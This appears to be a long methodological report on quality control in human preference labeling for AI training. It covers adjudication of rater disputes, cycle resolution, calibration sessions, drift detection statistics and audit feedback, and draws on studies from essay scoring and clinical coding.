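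If Marta, the adjudicator, knows that two raters disagreed, seeing their labels without names tells her nothing new, because she already knows that one chose A and the other B. Seeing who gave each label can influence her, though. Suppose Dan is right on 80% of comparisons and Priya, independently, on 70%. When they disagree, Dan is right only 63% of the time (0.24 / 0.38). If Marta sides with Dan in half of these disputes and judges the rest with 90% accuracy, her rulings are right 77% of the time, compared with 90% if the names were hidden.

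A vote count can also influence the adjudicator. If she sees that four raters chose A and one chose B, she may not look hard for a false claim in A that only the fifth rater noticed.

Hiding everything from Marta would also hide useful reasons, such as Priya's note that the dose is wrong. Marta can avoid most of the problem by working in two steps. She first judges the comparison without seeing any labels, names or reasons, and records her choice. She then reads the raters' reasons, without names, and can change her choice. If the team keeps both answers, it can see how often the reasons change her ruling and whether she had missed a fact or deferred to a confident note.

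### Settling a circle of preferences by algorithm

Some contradictions appear only when a team combines several comparisons. For CHEEMS, different raters compared overlapping sets of three responses to the same prompt. Their combined choices might favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, which makes it impossible to rank the three. Wen and colleagues resolve such cycles with an algorithm.

Suppose raters also preferred D to A, and B to E.

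1. The software draws an arrow from each preferred response to the one it beat. For a tie, it draws arrows both ways.
2. It searches for circles and finds A → B → C → A.
3. It merges A, B and C into one item, keeps the arrows to and from other responses, and repeats the search until no circles remain.
4. It sorts what is left. D comes first, then A, B and C tied, then E.

A tie is sensible if the circle comes from differences in taste, because if Marta picked a winner, she would only add her own taste to the raters'. Suppose Dan ranks the responses A, B, C, Priya ranks them B, C, A, and Tom ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox.

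The algorithm does worse when the circle comes from a mistake. If raters correctly put A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, but someone misclicks and puts E over A, the algorithm ties all five responses and loses the four correct preferences. A person who read A and E would probably spot the error and restore the full ranking. The algorithm can't do this because it uses only the raters' choices, not the text of the responses.

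Sending every contradiction to a person would be a lot of work, though. Human judgments conflicted with the final rankings 20.0% of the time on prompts from public datasets and 21.6% of the time on real users' requests. GPT-4o's judgments did so 25.9% and 31.7% of the time. To handle GPT-4o's contradictions, Wen and colleagues instead filtered its labels with a reward model trained on human labels.

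Merging also removes comparisons from the test. The CHEEMS benchmark has 2,492 prompts with five responses each, which makes ten pairs per prompt and 24,920 possible comparisons. Without ties, 17,600 remain, or 71%. Merging explains only part of the loss, because raters had already marked some of the missing pairs as ties. A team could keep more comparisons by merging circles of three automatically and asking a person about longer ones, where a single mistake can affect more comparisons.

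### Where to use adjudicated labels

Adjudicated labels are probably most valuable in test sets. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades. They used adjudicated grades only to choose the model's settings (3,737 images) and for the final test (1,958 images).

The better grades from adjudication revealed an improvement that majority-vote grades had mostly hidden. With sharper images, the model's ability to detect mild or worse disease seemed to rise only slightly when measured against majority-vote grades. Measured against adjudicated grades, the chance that it ranked a diseased image above a healthy one rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A developer choosing between two reward models could likewise miss a real difference if the test labels are poor.

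In training data, a single corrected label matters little unless the team also finds others with the same mistake.

Teams can also reuse adjudicated comparisons as reference items, mixed into raters' ordinary work to check accuracy. These items should have answers that follow from a fact or a written rule. The necklace comparison would be a bad choice because a careful rater could fail it, but it would make a good example for the guidelines, since raters learn more from a close call with an explanation than from an obvious case. Hazra and colleagues gave annotators three examples for each type of risk, one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline, and explained each label.

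Using rulings to score raters is riskier. A rater who loses points whenever the adjudicator overrules her has a reason to guess what the adjudicator likes. Scoring the labels that raters submit after a discussion encourages them to give way to whoever usually wins. It would be fairer to score each rater's first label, and only when the ruling rests on a fact or a rule that existed when the rater chose that label.

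### Errors that nobody disputed

When two raters make the same mistake, they agree, so their label never reaches an adjudicator. In the example with two 75% accurate raters, both are wrong on 6.25% of comparisons. These shared errors make up five eighths of the errors left after Marta settles every split with 90% accuracy. *When raters disagree, then what* reports a similar gap in a 1997 scoring session for a spoken English test. The test's third-rating procedure dealt with obvious disagreements but could miss other unusual ratings, so the study recommends adding a statistical check for those.

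Correcting only disputed labels also makes some parts of a dataset better than others. *The Quest for Consistency*, a paper by Palermo from a test-scoring company, gives the example of two students who write equally good answers. Two raters score Casey's answer, one giving it 0 and the other 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. A single rater gives Leila's answer 0, and nobody reviews that score. Palermo recommends double-scoring and resolving every answer, or dealing with the inconsistencies in other ways, such as adjusting scores statistically or rescoring the work of raters who do badly on benchmark answers.

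The main danger for a labeling team is a misleading quality figure. Suppose 400 of Marta's 2,000 comparisons go to two raters, each rater is wrong 6% of the time, and Marta settles every split correctly. One or two errors remain among the 400, an error rate of about 0.4%. The other 1,600, which have one rater each, contain about 96 errors, so the true rate for the batch is 4.9%. A team that judged the batch by its double-labeled part would underestimate the error rate by a factor of more than ten.

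Test sets can have a similar problem when an AI system helps determine which labels need review. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an AI system with 13 human graders in a national eye-screening program. If the system and the human grade agreed on an image's severity and no specialist had adjudicated it, the study treated that grade as correct. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found other eye studies in which specialists reviewed only the cases where the AI system and a single human grader disagreed.

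Adjudicating only the cases where a system and a grader disagree makes both look more accurate than they are. If each misjudges 10% of images on a two-way choice, and both misjudge the same 6% of all images, each will appear to be 96% accurate even when the adjudicator settles every disagreement correctly. A developer testing a reward model this way would count every mistake the model shares with the raters as a correct answer.

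A random sample of undisputed comparisons can reveal shared mistakes, as it can with labels that a model has approved. Marta can mix this sample with the disputes she adjudicates. If the software doesn't mark which comparisons are disputed, she has less reason to assume that a label is wrong.

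## Whether calibration sessions align judgment and stop drift

A calibration session is meant to make people judge future comparisons alike, whereas adjudication settles a single disputed one. Marta's team could spend its Monday session time labeling instead, so the sessions are worth holding only if they improve raters' judgments on comparisons nobody discussed.

### A session, step by step

Marta first draws ten comparisons at random from the past two weeks and adds ten that raters disputed. People learn more from the disputed ones, but only the random ones show how often the team agrees on ordinary work, so she keeps the two sets of results separate. Larger programs keep a stock of items ready. Supervisors on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests US schoolchildren, could draw on 300 responses to each new question, according to NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring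 Raters*.

Everyone then judges all 20 comparisons alone and writes a one-line reason for each choice. One of the disputed comparisons is about whether to rent or buy a house, which Marta's rule about everyday purchases left unclear. Six people choose the long answer and three choose the short one. The software shows the split without names. With a six-to-three split, only 18 of the 36 possible pairs of people agree.

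Next the group reads the reasons. Two of the three who chose the short answer wrote that housing is an everyday need, while most of the other six wrote that nobody buys a house every day. They split over the word "everyday" in the guidelines. The team would have looked up the answer if they had disagreed about a fact, and could have left a difference of taste unsettled. Marta speaks last so that nobody copies her, but a confident rater can still sway the group, as in a two-person discussion.

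Marta rules for the long answer and changes "everyday purchases" to "purchases that are easy to return or replace". A small rewording can help a lot. One exam's scoring guide gave 3 points for a "thorough and accurate" explanation with details that clearly supported the argument. The new version asked only for the required concept and two supporting details. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* reports that changes like this improved agreement between raters by up to 30%. Raters can count details more reliably than they can judge thoroughness. But the simpler rule may reward something else, such as a list of details with no argument, so Marta should try her new wording on old cases before she adopts it.

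Finally, everyone judges a fresh set of comparisons alone. One is about choosing a phone contract, which is easy to replace but hard to get out of. If the team disagrees on it, the new wording needs more work.

### Why agreement on the discussed comparisons proves little

If Marta skipped the fresh set and asked everyone to judge the original 20 again, they would probably agree on nearly all of them because they had just heard the answers. A rater could give the agreed answer by remembering "long answer for the house" without understanding the rule.

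Choosing disputed comparisons also inflates the apparent improvement in agreement. In the earlier example, two raters who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of comparisons. On a set they have just disagreed on, their agreement starts at 0%, and it would rise to 62.5% if they judged the set afresh without any discussion. Real raters partly repeat their earlier judgments, so the rise would be smaller, but a team could easily mistake it for an effect of the session.

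Yang and Liu (2026), in *ProcessPrefBench*, report a large gain in agreement after calibration. Their benchmark tests whether chatbots remember how a user likes work done, such as focusing more on a product's users than on its market share. Two people scored 30 chatbot answers from 0 to 2 on how well they followed such preferences. When they worked alone, their weighted kappa was 0.27. They then discussed the boundaries between scores and rescored the same 30 answers, and kappa rose to 0.72.

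The first figure shows that two people read the written criteria quite differently even though each score had its own description. The second shows that they could settle on a common reading of those 30 answers, but Yang and Liu state that it doesn't measure reliability on new items. The sample was also small, with a 95% interval for kappa from 0.52 to 0.87. One of the two people was an author of the paper and one of the users whose preferences the benchmark covers, so the other had some reason to defer.

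An AI judge that took no part in the discussion scored the same answers. Its weighted kappa with the two people after the discussion was 0.52 and 0.53. Yang and Liu don't report the figures from before the discussion, so it is unclear whether the two people moved closer to an outsider's reading or only to each other's. Their remaining disagreements were mostly about answers that required specialist knowledge, which talking about the scale can't supply. The non-expert gave those answers higher scores.

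In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) have raters calibrate on ten shared responses before they score other chatbot advice independently. Two outside raters who hadn't helped write the scoring guide scored 191 responses on three qualities, with a weighted kappa between 0.79 and 0.89. This is good evidence that outsiders can apply the guide consistently to varied answers. Without a figure from before calibration, though, we can't tell how much the ten shared responses helped.

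Marta can test her own sessions with 80 fresh comparisons, split at random into sets X and Y. Four raters judge X before the session and Y after it, and the other four do the reverse. Each set then appears equally often before and after, so it doesn't matter if one is harder. She should measure both how often raters agree with each other and how often they match a checked fact or written rule, since a session can improve agreement without improving those matches.

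### How essay-scoring programs calibrate raters

Testing companies have run large-scale calibration for decades. McClellan (2010) describes the usual steps in *Constructed-Response Scoring*. McClellan directed research on human scoring at ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions exam.

1. Raters study training papers, which are sample answers with scores and the reasons for them.
2. They practice on more answers and discuss the scores.
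3. Each rater scores another set alone. The leader asks everyone for their scores, then explains the score that experts gave.
4. Each rater takes a calibration test alone. A rater who fails gets more training and one more chance, and after a second failure can't score during that shift.

The third step looks much like Marta's session, except that the experts settled the scores before the meeting. The leader is teaching an existing standard, while Marta often has to create one as she goes.

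The full training can take days, and raters retake a calibration test at the start of every shift. They then work in teams of six to ten under a scoring leader, an experienced rater with a good record and a talent for mentoring. Several checks run while they work.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Backscoring | The leader rescores a random sample of each rater's finished work | The leader's own mistakes |
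| Validity responses | Raters score answers with known scores, without knowing which ones they are | Trouble with borderline answers, because experts pick clear examples |
| Double scoring | Two raters score the same answer | Mistakes that both make |
| Trend scoring | Current raters rescore answers from an earlier test | Mistakes that both groups make |

When backscoring reveals a wrong score, the leader corrects it and talks to the rater. If the problem persists, the program can remove the rater, cancel all of that person's scores and have others rescore the answers. McClellan calls this costly and says it happens only after the leader has consulted the test's developers and statisticians.

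### What training adds

Davis (2016), in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, followed 20 experienced English teachers as they scored recorded answers from the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. They scored 100 answers before training and 100 in each of three sessions afterward. According to Davis's earlier summary, *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment* (2014), the teachers had only scored examples, and no written scoring guide, in the session before training. They were still about as consistent as raters usually are on tests in actual use.

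The training then gave them the scoring guide, explained examples, and practice with feedback after every score. Afterward, they agreed more with each other and matched the reference scores more often. All 20 took the training, so practice could account for some of the improvement. But further practice in the later sessions hardly changed their consistency, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the training itself. Their accuracy kept rising a little in those sessions.

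The most accurate raters looked at the examples more often and took longer over their decisions. The examples may have made them more accurate, or careful people may be more likely to check examples. A labeling team could keep explained examples open beside the task with little effort, but a rater with a five-minute timer may not have time to check them.

#### Meeting in person or training online

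Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers (2010), in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*, compared three matched groups of 40 experienced raters. All three studied the same essays with the same written explanations, then scored 400 student essays on a four-point scale.

| Training | Hours of training | Exact match with experts' scores | Average correlation with other raters |
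|---|---|---|---|
| Online, at home | 3.4 | 57% | 0.81 |
| Online, at a scoring center | 4.75 | 58% | 0.78 |
| Face to face, at a scoring center | 12 | 57% | 0.77 |

The differences in quality were small enough to be due to chance. Face-to-face training took about three times as long, partly because the group had to wait for its slowest member.

The trainer stuck closely to the written explanations to keep the groups comparable. The experiment is therefore good evidence about teaching a settled standard, but it provides little evidence about meetings where people work out what a rule should mean. Marta could reasonably put her settled examples online for raters to study at their own pace, and keep the Monday meeting for cases like the house.

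#### Short tests and later accuracy

Of these raters, 98% passed at least one of three qualifying sets by scoring seven or more out of ten, but they later matched the experts on only about 57% of the essays. Giving people three chances explains part of the gap. A rater who is right 57% of the time has a 31% chance of passing any one set and a 67% chance of passing at least one of three. The qualifying essays may also have been easier.

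*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study of everyday scoring, suggests that qualification tests have some value. It covers 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to hidden check responses on an English test for US schools. Raters who had done better on the qualification test were slightly more accurate later. Those who had been off by two points on any test response, on a scale from 0 to 2, later differed from the experts' scores by an average of 0.02 points more than other raters did. Experience, education and a current teaching job didn't predict accuracy.

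*A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016) fits with this. Fourteen trainees who had passed a certification test gave scores with much the same statistical properties as those of 16 experienced raters. A labeling team choosing whom to trust with difficult comparisons should probably give test results more weight than years of service, and the test should have more than ten items. Raters in the 2022 study passed if they got seven out of ten right on either of two sets. Without the extra rule about two-point misses, a rater who is right 60% of the time would pass 62% of the time.

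The responses accounted for 22% of the variation in how far scores were from the experts', differences between raters for about 3%, and differences between teams for less than 1%. Most of the rest had no identified cause. This is a reason to plan sessions around the kinds of comparison where scores tend to differ from the experts', rather than assume a few bad raters are responsible. However, everyone in the study had passed the test and worked under supervision, and untrained raters might have differed much more.

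### How often to repeat it

Calibrating before every shift is expensive, so Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, tested whether raters could do it less often. They had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The effect of first-day calibration lasted for at least three days of scoring. They conclude that daily calibration may be unnecessary for these essays and that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy. The mix of scores in the study may have differed from what raters normally see, and the type of essay question seemed to affect the results.

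Time away from the work matters more. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* that raters were less accurate on live GRE essays after longer gaps between sessions. Forgetting is a plausible explanation, though raters with irregular schedules may also differ in other ways.

Neither study tested a fortnightly meeting. Together they suggest that Marta could rely less on a fixed schedule and hold a session when a guideline changes or a check shows drift. A rater who returns after three weeks away should do a practice set that day, even if the next meeting isn't for another week.

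*The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019) found that minimal online training greatly reduced the influence of raters' backgrounds and attitudes on their scores. It claims this benefit only for "the short run", which is another reason not to assume that the effect of one session lasts. The training went to especially harsh and lenient raters. People chosen for extreme scores tend to move toward the average even without training, so a fair test needs a comparison group of equally extreme raters who get none.

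### Using old comparisons to detect drift

Raters can keep agreeing with each other while their shared standard changes, for example if they all come to favor longer answers. Trend scoring can reveal this because current raters relabel old items, and their labels can be compared with the original ones.

Suppose Marta mixes 200 comparisons from March into September's work without telling the raters which ones they are. Each has a reference label based on a fact or a rule that hasn't changed. In March, the raters matched the reference label on 170 of them.

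| | Match in September | Miss in September |
|---|---|---|
| Matched in March | 152 | 18 |
| Missed in March | 6 | 24 |

The raters now match on 158, so their accuracy has fallen from 85% to 79%. McNemar's test, which suits two judgments of the same items, uses only the comparisons that changed:

(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0.

If changes in each direction were equally likely, a statistic of 6.0 or more would occur about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). An exact calculation, which is more reliable with only 24 changes, gives 2.3%. Some drift is therefore likely, but the 95% interval for the drop is wide, from about 1 to 11 percentage points.

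The test measures net movement in one direction. If 30 comparisons had moved each way, the statistic would be zero, even though the raters had changed their minds on 60. That would be inconsistency, which the test does not count as drift.

Marta also has to choose the old comparisons without regard to how the raters did on them. If she kept only those they got right in March, their accuracy could only fall. Ordinary slips on 5% of 200 comparisons would then change ten answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, and McNemar's statistic would be 10.

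#### Drift that comes from the sample

Many comparisons have no reference label, but a team can still check whether raters have moved toward shorter or longer answers. For this check, as with Dawid–Skene, the team should record labels as "short" and "long" instead of A and B.

The choice of old comparisons can make judgment appear to have shifted when it hasn't. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example in which a second rater repeats the common label 90% of the time and the rarer one 60% of the time. Suppose "short" is the common label and makes up 80% of March's labels.

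If Marta's 200 old comparisons have the same mix, 160 are labeled "short" and 40 are labeled "long". On a second judgment, 16 change from "short" to "long" and 16 change the other way, so the totals stay the same. That is 10% of the "short" labels but 40% of the "long" ones, because slips and close calls make up a larger share of the rarer label, and many change to the common one when someone looks again. If she instead picks 100 of each, to have enough long answers to study, 10 change from "short" to "long" and 40 change from "long" to "short". McNemar's statistic is then 30² / 50 = 18, which looks like very strong evidence that raters now favor short answers, although they are judging exactly as they did in March.

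Kappa also changes with the mix of labels, even when no one judges differently. In the example, it falls from 0.525 when 70% of the old labels are the common one to 0.50 at 80% and 0.41 at 90%.

In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) recommend comparing new judgments with second judgments from the original period. To do this, Marta needs a sample of March comparisons that two raters judged independently at the time. She then looks at "short" and "long" separately.

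| First label in March | Second rater in March said "short" | Rater in September says "short" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 of 100 | 96 of 100 | +6 points |
| Long | 40 of 100 | 58 of 100 | +18 points |

The March column shows how much two raters differed when no time had passed, so only the change from it counts as drift. To estimate the effect on ordinary work, she weights each row by its share of March's labels:

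0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 18 = 8.4 points.

Raters would now choose the short answer about 88% of the time instead of 80%. One of the tests that Donoghue and Sgammato studied divides this weighted change by its standard error:

E = Σ w × (new rate − old rate) / √(Σ w² × v),

where w is a row's share of the original labels and v is the variance of its change. Here E is about 2.6, and p is about 0.008.

Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 runs of each. The usual paired tests kept false alarms under control only when the old sample had the same mix of scores as the original work. The weighted test above gave false alarms about 2% of the time whatever the mix, and detected real drift slightly better than the other tests. It needs a reasonably large sample, because small shifts were much harder to detect with 50 responses than with several hundred. It also needs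 the original second judgments, which is another reason to store every vote.

### When drift hardly changes the result

Raters can drift without changing final scores much. Researchers at Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, analyzed three rounds of a US schools test from 2016 to 2018. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Raters became slightly harsher on short English answers, and on essays they became slightly harsher on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's final score was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

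A small drift in raters' preferences for length or tone may deserve attention even when a similar drift in essay scores would not. Shifts in opposite directions can partly cancel in an exam total, but a shared preference for longer answers doesn't cancel out in a reward model. If raters go from choosing the longer answer 60% of the time to 64%, its score lead under the Bradley–Terry formula grows from 0.41 to 0.58.

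### Repeated audits of clinical coding

In hospitals, clinical coders turn patients' records into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Like raters with a detailed policy, they apply rules someone else wrote, and an auditor can check their codes against the record.

Digital Health and Care Wales's *Clinical Coding Audit Methodology* describes how auditors in Wales check clinical codes. They get a random list of episodes of care from a national database, then read the written case notes and check the codes against national standards. At least 90% of primary codes and 80% of secondary codes must be correct. The list includes only episodes of ten days or less, so the results may not hold for long, complicated stays. In England, under guidance in use around 2018, hospitals were to audit 200 episodes or 2% of their total, whichever was smaller. A hospital with 100,000 episodes would therefore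 check only 0.2% of them.

England also had a national program of outside audits. From 2007, the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, drew random samples in four specialties at every hospital trust. Over about three years, the coding error rate fell from 16% to 11%, according to HFMA's *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain*, though trusts still varied widely. The audits may have helped, because trusts knew they would be checked and that errors could affect their payments. But every trust was audited, so there is no comparison group to show whether the rate would have fallen anyway.

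Later rounds are harder to compare. In the 2013/14 round, auditors checked 8,990 episodes at 50 trusts, according to CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* (2014). They picked 40 trusts because earlier audits had changed many of their payments, and the other ten at random. An average over all 50 would therefore make the health service look worse than it was. The 40 would also tend to improve at their next audit even if they did nothing, because some were picked because of an unlucky sample. A labeling team that sends its worst-scoring raters to extra calibration will see the same false improvement.

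For 2012/13, the Audit Commission reported that errors affected the price of 8.0% of the admitted patient care it sampled, but the net financial error was 0.3% because overcharges and undercharges largely canceled out. It found many errors in secondary diagnoses, often because patients' other conditions were poorly recorded. More meetings about coding rules won't fix a record that omits a patient's diabetes, and calibration sessions likewise won't help a preference rater judge a drug dose they have no way to check.

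### What carries over to comparisons

Explained examples, hidden check items and tests on unseen work should transfer well to comparisons that a fact or written rule can settle. The Welsh practice of setting different standards for different codes should transfer well too. For example, a team could require 95% accuracy on comparisons with a false medical claim and accept much lower accuracy on close calls about style.

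Rating chatbot responses is less like rating essays than it seems, though. An essay rater may read hundreds of answers to one question, so a few good examples cover most of what comes up. Within an hour, Marta's raters may see a prompt about necklaces, one about drug doses and one asking for a poem. Examples for one kind of prompt may not help with another, and the raters' calibration may not last the three days it did for GRE raters.

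Drift takes a different form in preference labeling than in essay scoring. An essay rater can become harsher and give everyone lower scores, but a rater who must choose between A and B can't mark both down. Instead, the rater may start giving more or less weight to length, caution or friendliness, or call more ties if the form allows them. Teams should therefore track how often raters call ties and how often they choose the longer answer, as well as their accuracy.

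Davis also asked the TOEFL raters to listen to pairs of recorded answers and decide whether both deserved the same score. They told the speakers apart less well than when they scored each answer alone, and many found it hard to remember the first recording. Preference raters can reread both responses, so they should have less trouble, but long responses and a short time limit could make comparison harder. Davis also found that raters' scores correlated slightly with the score they had just given. Shuffling a session's comparisons separately for each rater would keep the whole team from sharing that influence.

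Calibration also has a drawback that matters more when a team relies on majority votes. If Marta makes a bad ruling and everyone learns it, their mistakes become more alike. By the earlier formula for counting independent voters, five raters count as 3.6 independent ones if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, but only 1.9 at a correlation of 0.4. A team that collects five votes to learn about people's tastes should keep taste out of its sessions and use them to check that everyone has read the responses and understood the form.

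Preference guidelines change more often than exam scoring guides. McClellan notes that even exam answers can change from wrong to right, as when astronomers reclassified Pluto. Marta's new wording about purchases likewise changes the correct label for some of her old comparisons. Unless she relabels those or removes them from the drift check, raters who follow the new rule will appear to have drifted.

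## Whether audit feedback improves raters' labels

A calibration session teaches one rule to the whole team, but many of the mistakes found in an audit are particular to one rater. Marta found six wrong labels among the 100 she checked this week. Correcting those six fixes only 0.3% of the batch. Telling raters about their own mistakes could improve more labels, if they then make fewer mistakes in the ones nobody checks.

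### What reaches the rater

Suppose Priya preferred response A, a polished answer about a painkiller, and Marta, who audited her label, found that A recommends a dose above the limit in the official leaflet. Marta could send Priya a score, the corrected label or the reason for the correction.

| Message | What Priya can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Nine out of ten this week" | Worry or relax, since she doesn't know which label was wrong |
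| "Comparison 214 should be B" | Reread it, and perhaps wrongly conclude that Marta prefers shorter answers |
| "A's dose is above the leaflet's limit" | Check the leaflet the next time a dose comes up |

Timing matters too. *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), a study of online piecework by Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, distinguishes feedback given while people are still working on a set of tasks from feedback given afterward. Feedback during the work can change the next piece, but someone has to review quickly. On the platforms of the time, workers usually learned only whether the client had accepted their work, often days later. Marta audits on Wednesdays, so Priya could repeat a mistake for most of a week before hearing about it.

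The message may come from Marta, a vendor's manager, another rater or software. It may be only advice, or it may affect Priya's pay or her access to work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) offers a simple model of why those consequences matter. In this model, annotators either treat a comparison carefully or label it at random, and they may choose how often to be careful according to how the company checks and rewards them. A rater who is right 95% of the time when careful, but labels one comparison in ten at random, is right 90.5% of the time overall (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%). Explaining the dose rule may raise the 95%, but it won't do much about the random labeling, which depends on motivation.

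### Trials with health professionals

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have randomly assigned doctors, nurses and pharmacists to receive feedback on audits of their work. The latest edition of Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers research up to June 2020 and includes 292 trials. Most of the recipients were physicians, and the feedback was most often about prescribing and ordering tests.

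Feedback typically produced a small gain. In the 177 trials that compared it with no feedback on yes-or-no measures of good practice, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter showed no gain or a loss. An average weighted toward larger samples was 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 8.2.

A gain of 2.7 points would cut the error rate of Marta's raters from 6% to 3.3%, a worthwhile improvement. But professionals improved more when they started from a lower level, so her raters, who are already right 94% of the time, may gain less. Many trials also combined feedback with education or reminders, which may account for part of the improvement.

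Feedback seemed to work better when it covered a person's own results instead of a team's, compared those results with top performers' or a benchmark, and came with a plan for improvement. It also helped if a respected colleague who already knew the recipient was involved. Comparison with the average of all colleagues made no clear difference. Most of these findings come from comparisons between trials that also differed in other ways. Trials that tested two kinds of feedback against each other support comparing people with their peers and helping them identify the most important problems.

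It is less clear how often to give feedback. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports that an earlier edition of the review, covering 140 trials, found larger effects when people received feedback more than once. The latest edition found smaller effects with repeated feedback, perhaps because researchers repeated it where the problem was hard to fix. These findings don't justify a weekly schedule.

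Another trial comparing feedback with no feedback would probably add little. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* found that the estimated effect had stabilized by 2003, after 30 trials. Labeling teams would learn more from trials that compare types of feedback, such as giving raters only a corrected label or also giving them a reason for it.

### When feedback makes performance worse

Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 review, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, covers a much wider range of tasks. Across 607 effects, feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of people without it.

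But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of the cases (38%, according to the management book *Performance Management*). CEBMa, a center for evidence-based management, counts 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants behind the 607 effects, so many of the effects must have come from the same people.

Sampling error could not explain the cases where feedback did harm, and neither could whether the feedback was positive or negative. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that information about failure had a different average effect from information about success. A manager therefore can't assume that replacing all criticism with praise makes feedback safe.

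The studies covered too many kinds of work for the 38% figure to predict results in preference labeling, but it is a good reason to measure what happens after feedback.

### Feedback to crowd workers

Dow and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to labeling. They recruited 207 people on Mechanical Turk to write six reviews of products they owned. One group received no feedback. A second group checked their own reviews against a list of criteria, such as whether the review compared the product with others. In the third group, an expert checked each review against the same list and added comments while the worker wrote the next one. Everyone who finished earned $1.50, regardless of quality.

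The expert rated all the reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group a writer belonged to.

| Group | Workers who entered | Workers analyzed | Average rating | Change per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 67 | 49 | 5.69 | −0.03 |
| Self-assessment | 67 | 20 | 6.35 | +0.25 |
| Expert feedback | 73 | 36 | 6.01 | +0.10 |

Both kinds of assessment produced better-rated reviews, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. The improvement over time was clear only for self-assessment.

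The main weakness is the number of people missing from the analysis. Some had plagiarized, some took breaks that disrupted the timing of the expert's feedback, and others dropped out early. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that assessment may have driven away poor workers as well as helped the rest learn. Self-assessors' rising ratings are some evidence of learning, since a one-time departure of weak workers wouldn't make the others improve. However, when other crowd workers judged the same reviews, their judgments did not differ significantly between the groups.

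Expert feedback did lead workers to revise more, changing 165 characters on average compared with 92 after self-assessment. This may be because they feared losing their pay if they ignored an expert, though the instructions hadn't threatened that.

The expert spent about 60 hours judging the reviews, whereas self-assessment took none of the expert's time. Marta could add self-assessment by having raters tick "I read both responses to the end" and "I checked any dose" before submitting. She shouldn't use the ticks to measure quality, because self-assessors rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the expert's.

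### Feedback to essay raters and examiners

Elder, Knoch and two colleagues asked in 2005 whether individual feedback improves the training of essay raters, and reported a positive outcome. In their 2007 follow-up, however, eight raters scored essays before and after online training and improved little, according to *An evaluation of an online rater training program* (Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman, 2016). Raters who liked the program improved more.

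Larger and better-controlled studies have since found benefits. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 new raters to receive no feedback, one round of feedback or two. Both feedback groups became less extreme in their harshness or leniency than the group without feedback. Raters who received two rounds also scored less erratically than those who received one.

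Only part of this result applies to preference labeling, because raters who choose between A and B have no general severity to correct. Feedback could still make their choices less erratic.

The reasons for a correct score matter more for preference labels, and Attali (2020) tested feedback that gives them in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*. In two experiments, new raters received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the answers they scored. Some read a written explanation of the correct score, and others saw a form listing the answer's strengths and weaknesses. Feedback improved raters' accuracy compared with no feedback, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation.

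Writing explanations for every rater usually takes too much effort. Attali proposes collecting scores and reasons for some answers from one group of raters during their normal work, then showing a summary to everyone else who scores those answers. Marta could do the same with 20 comparisons. She would first need to check the facts in the answers, because if most of the first group preferred a polished answer with a wrong dose, the rest would learn that mistake from the summary.

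Practice alone can also improve accuracy. The controlled experiment in *Rater training*, a 2017 paper on personnel selection, found that repeated practice ratings helped and that feedback on them increased the gain. A team that compares raters before and after feedback, with no control group, will attribute any gain from practice to the feedback.

*“On the same page”?* found that feedback had no significant effect on the marking of 16 family doctors who examined medical students. Each doctor received a written summary of everyone's marks over the previous 18 months and could compare their own marks with the others'. Afterward, the doctors' estimates of their own severity were less accurate. Sixteen examiners are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But unlike the explanations in Attali's experiments, a table of past marks doesn't tell people what to do differently.

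### Feedback to people who work on AI responses

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of audit feedback on people who compare AI responses. Studies of preference labeling often give everyone feedback and vary something else. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), for example, compared groups using three labeling forms. All 15 annotators practiced on 100 examples with feedback and attended regular calibration sessions, so differences between the groups can't show what effect the feedback had.

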